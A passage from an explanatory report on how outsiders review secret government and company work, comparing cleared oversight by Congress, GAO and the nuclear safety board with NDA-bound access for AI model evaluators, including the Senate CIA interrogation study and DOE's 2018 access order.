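# Outside Review of Secret Work: Cleared Access by Law and Access under Non-Disclosure Agreements

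## Two kinds of secret and two ways to let outsiders in

Outside review of secret work is the examination of a government's or company's confidential activities by people outside the organization. Governments design nuclear weapons and run intelligence operations in secret. Companies guard drug formulas, chemical processes and the inner workings of their artificial intelligence (AI) models. Where such work could do serious harm, legislators, auditors, scientists and specialist testers are sometimes allowed to examine it. In this report, the host is the agency or company under review, and the reviewer is the outsider.

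Outsiders get access to secret work in two main ways. In cleared review, reviewers have official permission to see classified information, through a security clearance or, for members of Congress, through their office. Congressional committees have this kind of access, as do the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the audit agency of Congress), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (a small federal body concerned with safety at nuclear weapons sites) and JASON (a group of scientists who advise the government, largely on defense). In NDA-bound access, a company admits reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may reveal. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have given this kind of access to evaluators (outside organizations that test models or examine safety practices) and have made comparable agreements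 with government AI institutes.

The two arrangements overlap, since most cleared reviewers also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They differ in where the permission comes from and what else comes with it.

### State secrets

In the United States, official secrecy rests mostly on presidential orders. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), traces the practice to a 1940 order by Franklin Roosevelt. The Supreme Court has never directly settled how far Congress may constrain the president in this area, though it has suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures. The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009 (text on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page).

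Under that order, an official with classification authority chooses one of three levels based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential is for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fit one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. The government must also own or control the information or have had it produced, so a private company's own research normally falls outside the system.

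A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to some level. To see any particular secret, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which the order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires that specific information for a lawful and authorized governmental function. An outside reviewer with the right clearance may therefore still need the agency under review, or others in the executive branch, to agree that the review requires a particular file.

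Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts how the civilian scientists who advised the American military from 1940 imposed a strict need-to-know rule on themselves, so that each person saw only what a given task required. They wanted to convince officers that academics could keep secrets. The secretary of their committee later thought that such strictness had been unnecessary, but that it had probably made the armed services more willing to share information. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, then applied need-to-know to everything.

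Some programs, called special access programs, limit access beyond what their classification level would require. Only a few senior officials may create one without the president's authorization, and unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access will not protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office, a National Archives body, oversees the classification system, but an agency head may limit its access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive.

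A separate law governs nuclear weapons data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Quist describes such data as "born classified", meaning that they are classified without anyone having to mark them, whether or not the government owns them. Current practice is slightly less strict. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats new data that fit the definition as classified until a Department of Energy official makes an initial determination. If someone in the United States generated the information privately, without a government contract, the energy secretary or the deputy secretary must make that determination in writing.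 Restricted Data also have no automatic expiry, whereas other classified information normally has an end date no more than 25 years away.

### Company secrets

A company cannot classify information, but it can keep it secret and sue people who take it. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific, technical or similar information, in almost any form, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, lists actual secrecy as a third condition and adds that facts an employee has merely memorized can qualify. For an AI developer, the definition plausibly covers training methods, unreleased test results and model weights (the numbers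 that training produces and the model uses to run).

No official decides in advance that something is a trade secret, and trade secrets have no classification level or set end date. The reasonable-measures condition also gives a company a legal reason to be careful with visitors, because showing a secret to someone who hasn't promised to keep it could weaken a later claim to have protected it. Companies usually deal with this risk by having visitors sign an NDA.

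An NDA is an ordinary contract. The parties define what counts as confidential, and the reviewer promises not to disclose it or to use it for anything except the agreed purpose. The definition can extend well beyond trade secrets to include the reviewer's own findings or the existence of the agreement. A reviewer who breaks the promise mainly risks a civil suit, though stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. METR, a nonprofit that develops tests for dangerous AI capabilities, has said that all its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was under NDA, and that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

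Cleared reviewers face heavier penalties for disclosure, including prosecution, but written rules limit what the host can call secret. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Cleared people who think a classification is improper may challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel. But the challenge procedure excludes documents that a person must submit for prepublication review under a non-disclosure agreement, which may well include a reviewer's own manuscript, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court. Even so, the definition of a trade secret has no equivalent limit, because it depends on the information's value and the measures taken to protect it, regardless of the owner's motive. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures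 to officials, but they do not permit a reviewer to publish confidential findings.

### Why secrecy makes review both more needed and harder

Journalists, competitors, courts and customers all look at open work for their own reasons, and any of them may find its mistakes. Secrecy shuts most of them out. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) argues that overclassification keeps the public and lawmakers from seeing whether government actions are lawful, effective or financially responsible.

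Secrecy can also keep insiders from understanding each other's work. Quist reports that dividing work into secret compartments at the Manhattan Project's uranium plant in Oak Ridge "allegedly" almost led to a criticality accident, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The qualifier is his, and the case should be treated only as an allegation. Still, such secrecy can create a danger because people who do not know what a material is for may not know how to handle it safely.

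The same barriers hinder the reviewer, who has to request material without knowing what exists. GAO must make its requests to intelligence agencies in writing and state their purpose. The host knows which files are relevant and can answer a poorly targeted question truthfully without revealing them. Even the total amount of classified material is unknown. According to Harper, the last government-wide figures are for 2017, when officials reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. A derivative decision is one in which someone reproduces or summarizes material that is already classified. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

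Readers of a review can easily misjudge it because they cannot inspect the evidence or repeat the work. In the GPT-4 pilot, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested early versions of the model. It could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI itself disclosed these limits and acknowledged that the final model had relevant improvements. Even so, enough people took METR for an auditor that METR published a clarification saying the pilots did not amount to an audit or to meaningful oversight.

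Secrecy can still serve a real purpose. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. Each reviewer a host admits is one more person who could leak a secret of that kind, so a host may resist for good reasons as well as bad ones, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

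### Holding, demanding, reporting and compelling

"Access" can mean permission to hold a secret, a right to demand it, a right to report on it, or power to make the host act. A reviewer can have one of these without the others.

A clearance or an NDA permits someone to hold a secret but doesn't oblige anyone to hand it over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), congressional staff generally need clearances and must sign non-disclosure agreements, and House members swear an oath of secrecy that senators do not. Each House member may have no more than two cleared personal staff, so even a member with a strong claim to a document may have very few people who can help read it.

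A right to demand information comes from law, such as a committee's subpoena power or the statute under which GAO audits agencies. Even then, the host may still decide much of what outsiders see. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), the head of each intelligence agency decides what GAO may see. Agencies may not refuse categorically and must justify a denial in writing, but they generally withhold information about core intelligence work, such as collection operations, when GAO is reviewing that work. An evaluator without a contractual right to particular material can only ask for it.

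A cleared auditor who can report classified information to a superior or a committee may still be barred from making it public. Congress's two intelligence committees have the unusual power to vote to disclose classified information in the public interest. If the president formally objects within five days of notice, the full chamber may take up the question. As of early 2023, the Congressional Research Service could identify only one occasion on which the House had invoked the procedure.

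The power to make the host act is the rarest of the four. When GAO makes recommendations about an intelligence agency, the 2011 directive requires the agency to send Congress a written statement about them within 60 days, but it does not require the agency to follow them. A reviewer without this power can change what a host does only by persuading it or by telling someone who can give it orders.

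The main channels compare as follows. The entries describe the general position in 2026, in the United States except where another country appears.

| Channel | May hold the secret? | May demand it? | May report on it? | Can make the host act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes: members by office, staff by clearance | Yes, by subpoena, though the executive branch may resist | Yes, within Congress; public release usually needs a vote or negotiation | Indirectly, through budgets and legislation |
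| GAO | Yes, with cleared staff | Yes, by statute, but weakly in intelligence | Yes, to Congress; classification limits public versions | No; agencies must answer recommendations |
| Nuclear safety board | Yes, with cleared staff | Yes, by statute | Yes, subject to classification | No; the energy secretary must answer but may reject its advice |
| JASON | Yes, with cleared members | No; the sponsor supplies information | To the sponsor, which largely controls release | No |
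| AI evaluators | Yes, usually under NDA | Only what the contract promises | Only as the contract allows | No, unless the contract provides for it |
| Government AI institutes (US and UK) | Yes, by agreement with the developer | No general power over developers | Within the agreement and any classification rules | No |

Cleared review and contractual access can overlap. JASON's members have clearances but work under contract for the agencies that want their advice, so in the table they are closer to an AI evaluator than to GAO. A drug or chemicals regulator combines the two differently. It can require a company by law to submit secrets, and then has to protect them as confidential business information, meaning company information that the law restricts it from releasing.

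AI testing has begun to combine both kinds of secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of private companies' AI models. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that developers would give the government access to a model 30 days before releasing it to any other organization. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars officials from using it to create mandatory pre-clearance. A tester could have to keep both the government's test and the company's model confidential, with no right to demand access to either.

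Calling a review "cleared" or "independent" therefore settles very little. Anyone who sets one up, or has to decide how far to trust one, needs answers to more particular questions:

- Who lets the reviewer in, and can the host refuse, stall or end the visit?
- How will the reviewer find out what there is to ask for?
- Who decides which people are fit to see the secrets, and does the host have a veto?
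- Where do the secrets stay during the review, and what happens if one gets out?
- Which systems, records and staff do the terms cover, and for how long?
- Who can cut passages from the report, on what grounds, and will readers be able to tell?
- Does the host have to reply to the findings, or change anything?
- Who pays the reviewers, and what do they stand to lose by displeasing the host?

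## Access by legal right for congressional committees and federal auditors

Federal law requires the intelligence agencies to report to two committees of Congress and nearly every agency to show GAO its records, so the committees and GAO can begin a review without relying on an agency's goodwill. But several of these duties have exceptions, and the agency is the first to decide whether one applies.

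### From the 1970s investigations to a duty to report

Until the mid-1970s, a few senior members of Congress oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), mostly informally. In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which set rules for how presidents told Congress about covert actions. These are operations to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. In 1975, after press reports of illegal spying on Americans, a Senate committee under Frank Church and a House committee under Otis Pike investigated the intelligence agencies. Church's committee documented domestic spying and plots to kill foreign leaders. The Senate created a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House created its own in 1977.

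Much of the present law dates from 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials sold arms to Iran without telling Congress. Conner explains in *Intelligence Oversight* that the 1991 act repealed Hughes-Ryan, defined covert action in statute for the first time and banned retroactive presidential approval.

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action. Intelligence activities can begin without the committees' approval.

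Agency heads have a parallel duty under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. They must report significant failures as well as plans, and give either committee any material in their custody that it requests for its work. These duties apply only so far as they are consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". But the general provisions bar agencies from reading the law as permission to withhold information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Together, the two clauses seem to let an agency be careful about how it tells a committee, but not treat the committee as an outsider. Neither clause names anyone to settle a disagreement or sets a penalty for silence. In practice the agency decides first, and the committee has to find out and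 object.

The most restricted programs have their own rules. An intelligence agency may not establish a controlled access program (its version of a special access program) until it notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers. For programs created since December 23, 2024, it also may not spend money before giving that notice. Each agency must also supply a yearly list of its active and terminated compartments, which helps reviewers who would otherwise have to guess what exists.

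The Defense Department reports its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees. Under the U.S. Code, it must notify them of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. The secretary also had to send them annual reports on each program's milestones and costs, but a note in the Code lists those duties as ending on December 31, 2021. If the secretary judges that including a detail in a required report would harm national security, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive that detail.

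### Covert action and briefings for eight people

Covert action has the most detailed procedure. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to find in writing that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding must specify which agencies will take part, and it cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute. The president must report it in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

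In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit notice of a covert action to eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this option to legislation of 1980. The president must explain the restriction in writing, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, every committee member gets access to the finding unless the president submits a new explanation. The president may also give no advance notice, but must then explain why and inform the committees "in a timely fashion". The law doesn't set a number of days for this.

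Officials have often barred staff and note-taking from such briefings, although the statute imposes neither restriction. Under these conditions, a member can do little with information about a complex program. In July 2003, after a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance program, Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate committee, complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a copy of the letter because he had no other way to record his concern.

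This failure may surface only years later, as a dispute over who said what. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, and the CIA publicly disagreed over what the agency had told her in 2002 about waterboarding. The law now requires the president to record which members received a finding and on what date, but such a record would not show how much they learned at the briefing.

### Why members need no clearance, and what leverage they have

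Members of Congress need no security clearance because they hold their positions under the Constitution. If they needed one, the executive branch could choose its overseers by denying clearances.

Staff have no such standing. The Congressional Research Service describes a cap on cleared aides and a House rule that bars aides in members' personal offices from Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that protects much intelligence about sources and methods. Each senator may have two cleared personal aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Most of the detailed reading therefore falls to committee staff. The committee chair decides which staff jobs need a clearance and must make the requests, so the minority formally depends on the majority even for its own cleared staff.

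When an agency holds back, a committee has three main levers:

- **Subpoena.** A committee can order an agency to produce documents or a witness. If the agency refuses, a criminal contempt case depends on the Justice Department, which is part of the same executive branch and normally declines to prosecute when the president has claimed executive privilege.
- **Budget.** Intelligence agencies may spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, with some exceptions that require notice to the committees. They may not spend any available funds on an activity for which Congress has denied funding. This is the strongest of the three, but the committee has to know about an activity before it can cut off the money.
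- **Confirmations.** The Senate must approve the heads of the main agencies, and a senator can ask for documents before voting. In 2013 the Obama administration let the Senate committee see legal opinions on killing Americans suspected of terrorism while the committee was considering John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA. The House has no such power.

### The Senate study of CIA detention and interrogation

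According to a later study by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used coercive interrogation that in some cases amounted to torture. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the study's history in a speech on December 9, 2014, published in the Congressional Record as *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014).

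At first the CIA gave details only to the committee's chairman and vice chairman. The full committee first heard about the interrogation techniques on September 6, 2006, in a short meeting on the day President George W. Bush publicly disclosed the secret prisons.

In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that CIA personnel had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations in 2005. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told the committee that the agency had considered this acceptable partly because Congress had not asked to see the tapes, and that it would have provided them on request. The committee could not have asked, because it did not know the tapes existed. Feinstein added that, according to CIA records, the tapes were destroyed shortly after agency lawyers raised the concern that Congress might find out about them. Reviewers who can get only what they ask for will miss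 things. They can suspect this is happening when important facts keep reaching them through the press and the host explains that nobody had asked.

Hayden offered written cables about the interrogations in place of the tapes. By early 2009, four staff members, two chosen by each party, had read and summarized the cables, which described far more brutal treatment than Hayden had. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program. Its staff reviewed more than 6.3 million pages of CIA records, including cables, emails, chat logs and inspector general reports. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve the resulting study, which ran to more than 6,700 pages, with 38,000 footnotes. A CNN fact sheet carried by the television station KEYT put the cost at $40 million. Feinstein's office attributed most of that to the CIA, which had paid contractors to read the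 documents before her staff could see them.

The early agreement between the parties did not last. In August 2009 the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the destroyed tapes to cover possible crimes in the interrogations themselves. Kit Bond, the committee's vice chairman, cited this when he withdrew the Republicans from the study. The CIA also cited it in declining to instruct its employees to give interviews. Democratic staff therefore wrote the study from documents and records of interviews conducted by others, and six of the seven Republican members issued a dissent. The minority's boycott and a much narrower vote at the end than at the start were warning signs of partisanship, visible well before anyone outside could read the findings. A later vote of 12 to 3 to release the summary suggests that some senators who would not endorse the study still wanted the public to see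 it.

#### The CIA's answer

In its June 2013 response, the CIA accepted that it had prepared for and managed the program badly, but denied having systematically misled the rest of the government. It also maintained that detainees subjected to the techniques had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks and save lives. Brennan said after publication that nobody could know whether the techniques themselves had produced the intelligence. The Republican dissenters wrote that they had "no doubt" the detention program had saved lives. Both they and Brennan objected that the committee had not interviewed the officers involved.

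The committee had examined 20 cases that the CIA cited as successes. Feinstein reported that the CIA's claim was wrong in every case, because the decisive information had come from elsewhere, the interrogations had played no part, or the supposed plot had posed no real threat. She said the study did not claim that detainees had never provided intelligence. The committee corrected one bullet point after the CIA's response and noted its remaining disagreements in footnotes.

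The lack of interviews weakens some conclusions more than others. A dated cable is good evidence of when the CIA learned something, and most of the 20 cases depend on that timing. It is weaker evidence of what officials believed when they briefed Congress, and so of whether they meant to mislead.

#### The search of the committee's computers

Committee staff read the records at a CIA site, on a computer network the agency had set up for them. In March 2014 Feinstein told the Senate that CIA personnel had twice removed material from that network in 2010, about 920 documents or pages in all, without telling the committee.

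The CIA also searched the committee's part of the network to learn how staff had obtained an internal agency review of the same records, a document the CIA considered privileged. Feinstein believed that the staff had obtained the review properly and that it supported some of the study's most serious findings. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A review board he had appointed later recommended no discipline. It found that the two sides had no common understanding of how each should handle a suspected security breach.

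A host that runs the reviewer's computers can watch the review and remove evidence from it. Before receiving any documents, a reviewer who has to work on a host's system should agree with the host in writing on who may search the system, who may delete from it, and who keeps the logs.

#### Redaction and release

The committee sent its summary and findings to the president for declassification in April 2014. On August 1 it received a redacted version. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said more than 85 percent of the text remained. Feinstein objected that the redactions made the report hard to understand and kept the committee from substantiating its findings. After four months of negotiation, the White House said 7 percent of the final version was redacted. Such percentages can be misleading, because deleting a few names or places may be enough to hide the evidence for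 a claim.

According to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014), the public received a 6-page foreword, 19 pages of findings and a 499-page summary. Together they are about 8 percent as long as the full study. Feinstein's foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) notes that the full text stayed classified, although it had become an official Senate report. Years later, a plaintiff sued the committee for a copy, and the Senate took up a resolution to have its own lawyers represent the committee (Congressional Record, 2021).

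### Publishing over the president's objection

The Senate committee's power to vote for disclosure comes from Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee. The committee must notify and consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders before notifying the president. If the president objects within five days, the committee may refer the question to the full Senate, which can approve the disclosure, refuse it or return the question to the committee.

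The Congressional Research Service (2025) still lists the Senate's procedure for releasing classified information among the ways to declassify intelligence, but the Senate has made little use of it. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) found that the full Senate had apparently never voted to release information this way, perhaps partly because the steps are so elaborate.

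After the disclosure that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, members of the Senate committee said they had wanted to warn the public but that classification had prevented them. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) pointed out that Section 8 would have allowed them to try. Critics told the newspaper that Congress had been unwilling to openly question the agencies' claims that something had to stay secret. The procedure may still help in negotiations, because an administration that refuses every compromise might provoke a vote. But the threat is weak because the Senate has so rarely come close to acting on it. Even with the detention study, the committee negotiated for four months and never asked the full Senate to overrule the president.

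A member of Congress acting alone has fewer options than a committee. Senator Chris Murphy tried to challenge the classification of a report to Congress on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*, the panel that hears classification appeals refused to consider an appeal from him or any other member of Congress.

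### GAO's power to demand records

GAO can examine far more of the government than the intelligence committees, but it has a weaker legal right to see intelligence information. It may begin a review on its own initiative, on an order from either chamber or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* obliges every agency to give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, activities and finances.

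The law also provides a remedy for constructive denial, in which an agency effectively refuses a request by leaving it unanswered. If a record does not arrive within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority and the reason for the request. The agency head has 20 days to respond and must describe what is being withheld and why. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it may report the matter to the president, the attorney general, Congress and others. It may sue 20 days after that report, which is about 40 days after the written request at the earliest. If the agency head disobeys the court's order, the court can punish the agency head for contempt.

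Congress gave GAO the right to sue for records in 1980. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Cheney for the records of an energy policy group he had led, and argued in its *Walker v. Cheney reply* brief that the statute treats the vice president as the head of an agency. A federal judge dismissed the case because he found that the Comptroller General lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress expressly authorized GAO to bring civil actions to obtain the records it needs, and told the courts to recognize that authority.

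The Government Accountability Office (GAO) cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record concerns internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Neither may delegate that decision, and the certification must include a full explanation.

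The intelligence exception bars GAO from suing for the records it covers, but it does not repeal the general duty to give GAO information. An intelligence agency can therefore be legally required to give GAO a record that no court will order it to produce. GAO and the intelligence agencies have argued about this for decades.

### The dispute over auditing intelligence

In 1988 the Justice Department advised the White House that Congress had made its intelligence committees the only channel for getting intelligence information from the executive branch. On that view, GAO had no right to see any. In *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2022), McClanahan, a lawyer who wants GAO to have a larger role, traces later resistance to GAO back to this opinion. Gene Dodaro, then acting Comptroller General, wrote in 2010 that neither the wording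 of the oversight law nor its history supported the Justice Department's argument. The current wording favors Dodaro, at least on its face, because it creates duties to the committees without saying that no one else may ask for information.

Agencies differed in how they dealt with GAO. A 1994 CIA memorandum recommended a "hard line" against GAO. At the same time, a GAO team was working full time inside NSA, according to MuckRock, which published the memo. MuckRock's Emma Best found little in the memo to suggest that GAO posed a security risk; the CIA mainly argued that it had a legal right to refuse. In 2001 a House committee held a hearing on the CIA's refusal to cooperate, and the agency sent no one to testify.

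The Pentagon has generally been more open. In a 2009 instruction, it told its agencies not to "categorically" deny GAO access to foreign intelligence, according to FAS's *DoD Should Not "Categorically" Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* (2009). A year later, it issued a directive allowing cleared GAO staff into special access programs if the official in charge agreed after consulting the chair and senior minority member of a defense or intelligence committee. Aftergood (2010) pointed out in *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* that the White House was then threatening to veto a bill that would have confirmed GAO's right to audit intelligence programs.

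Congress settled for less. It ordered the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access, and the result was the 2011 directive that lets agency heads decide what GAO sees, Intelligence Community Directive 114. It also tells agencies to presume that they will cooperate, to warn GAO of delays and to look for an alternative when they cannot provide exactly what it requests. What GAO can expect to see depends on the material:

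| Material | Rule under Directive 114 |
|---|---|
| Finished intelligence already in circulation and relevant to the review | Agencies generally provide it |
| Information on running a government-wide program | Agencies generally provide it |
| Anything about a program in the national intelligence budget | Agencies may not refuse for that reason alone |
| Collection, analysis, counterintelligence and intelligence funding | Agencies generally withhold it from audits of those activities and decide case by case in other reviews |
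| Sources and methods, and covert action | Agencies do not provide it |
| Information from another agency | GAO needs that agency's consent or must ask it directly |

The FBI had stalled a GAO review of its counterterrorism work, and the Justice Department had argued that most of the positions involved were outside GAO's authority because the intelligence budget paid for them. The directive helped GAO by ruling out that argument. Dodaro welcomed the presumption of cooperation but warned that agencies had used very broad definitions of intelligence before and could do so again, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*.

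Under the CIA's rule for applying the directive, also from 2011, a committee's sponsorship may do little to help GAO. If an intelligence committee asks GAO to obtain material that the directive lets the CIA withhold from GAO, the CIA answers the committee directly and leaves that material out of its reply to GAO. The committee then has the material but must analyze it without GAO's auditors. That loss may well matter, because McClanahan reported in 2022 that GAO had more employees cleared for Top Secret compartmented intelligence than the two committees had staff.

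Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that GAO had been able to look at matters such as facilities and contract management in the intelligence agencies, so McClanahan goes too far in concluding that the directive leaves GAO "basically nothing" to investigate there. But those subjects do not include the agencies' operations. If GAO's published work on an intelligence agency covers only buildings and purchasing, a reader should not assume that the agency's operations passed an audit.

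### Public versions, and what agencies do with the advice

GAO must give a record the same confidentiality as the agency that supplied it, and GAO staff face the same penalties for disclosure as the agency's staff. When a review draws on classified material, GAO can send the full report to the committees and cleared officials, and then prepare a public version. The agency reviews the text for classified or sensitive information, and GAO removes whatever the agency identifies, because GAO cannot declassify another agency's secrets. The public version normally includes a notice that a classified one exists, with a general description of what GAO left out, so outside readers know to ask a member of Congress to read the rest. According to Aftergood, GAO has issued many unclassified reports even on special access programs. It has also reported on other reviewers of secret work, including the nuclear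 safety board.

GAO tracks how many of its recommendations agencies carry out. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the energy secretary, reports that agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations made five years earlier. The rate was 73 percent for the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons complex. Because these rates are measured after five years, they do not show how quickly agencies act. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) also reports 77 percent for proposals on duplication and cost savings, but that is a separate measure, which includes actions by Congress and proposals that Congress or an agency has only partly addressed.

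These rates are high for a body that can only recommend, but they cover all of GAO's work, most of it on programs that are not secret, so they do not show how often intelligence agencies comply. They also leave out advice that GAO never gave because it could not see the records, and they count a minor fix the same as a major one. In April 2025, GAO told the Department of Energy to treat 30 recommendations as priorities, and by July 2026 the department had carried out five. In its letter, GAO reminds Congress that it can hold hearings on the rest or withhold funds.

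## Keeping access when the host resists: the nuclear weapons safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews only the Department of Energy. Federal law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, but the board has no power to enforce that right. The department restricted the board's access in 2018, and Congress responded by strengthening the law. The department restricted access again in 2025 and 2026, which led to what the board calls the most significant access problems in its history.

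### How the board works

For about 40 years after the Manhattan Project, the officials who ran nuclear weapons production had little outside supervision on health or the environment. According to AllGov's profile *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the press reported in the 1980s on contaminated air, soil and water at weapons sites and on unsafe work with radioactive materials. Congress investigated and created the board in 1988. The Department of Energy both operates the sites and regulates their safety, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) describes the board as the only government agency that provides independent technical oversight of safety there.

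The law gives the board five seats. In July 2020 the board covered more than 150 facilities at ten sites. In fiscal year 2019 about 65 of its 90 staff worked in its technical office. Resident inspectors, usually two to a site, work at Hanford in Washington State, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The inspectors watch daily operations and write weekly reports. Staff in Washington, D.C., review designs, safety analyses and operating data, and try to settle problems informally before the board makes a formal complaint.

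The board can send the energy secretary formal recommendations, but it cannot set rules for the sites or fine anyone. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the reasons. If the secretary accepts, the department must write a plan for carrying it out. The board can also legally require the secretary to report on a subject by a set date.

The secretary may deny information to a person who lacks a suitable clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. Clearance and need are the ordinary conditions for seeing classified information, and the board reads them as applying to individuals, not to the board as a whole. The department has claimed wider grounds for refusal.

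### The 2018 order

Until 2018 the department followed a manual for dealing with the board that the two had first developed together in 1996. In 2017 a council of national laboratory directors complained that the department had let the board become the de facto regulator of all its operations, including work unrelated to national security. The department replaced the manual as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. On April 26, 2018, it sent a draft to the board's chairman, who suggested changes. It issued the final version, Order 140.1, on May 14, adopting some of his suggestions but not those about which facilities and people the board could oversee.

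The order narrowed the board's access and authority in several ways:

- The law promised access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The order left out the reference to the board's judgment, so the department would decide what was necessary.
- Officials could withhold pre-decisional material, such as drafts and records of discussions that come before a final decision.
- The order did not apply to facilities where, in the department's view, an accident could have only local consequences.
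- It defined the public as people outside the site boundaries, which took workers out of the board's remit.
- Officials could refuse a request if releasing the information would violate the Privacy Act.

In the same month, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, began excluding the board's staff from certain meetings at Pantex where experts deliberate whether work on nuclear explosives is safe. Reports going back to 1993 mention the board's staff attending these meetings.

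The board's chairman wrote to the secretary in September 2018 that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the Board's ability to perform its statutory mandate". In April 2019 he told a House subcommittee that the members unanimously believed the order conflicted with a plain reading of the law.

The department had a good point about the old manual, which said that the board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations. The law gives the board no such power. Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary, argued that the manual had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and the board, which advises it. The secretary wrote in December 2018 that the order did not hinder cooperation or prevent the board from doing its work, and that the law itself treated workers and the public differently.

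The argument about workers was weaker. Since 1990 the department had accepted at least seven recommendations on worker safety without objecting that the board lacked authority to make them. The department's lawyers drafted an opinion to support the new definition of the public but never finished it.

### Congress amends the law

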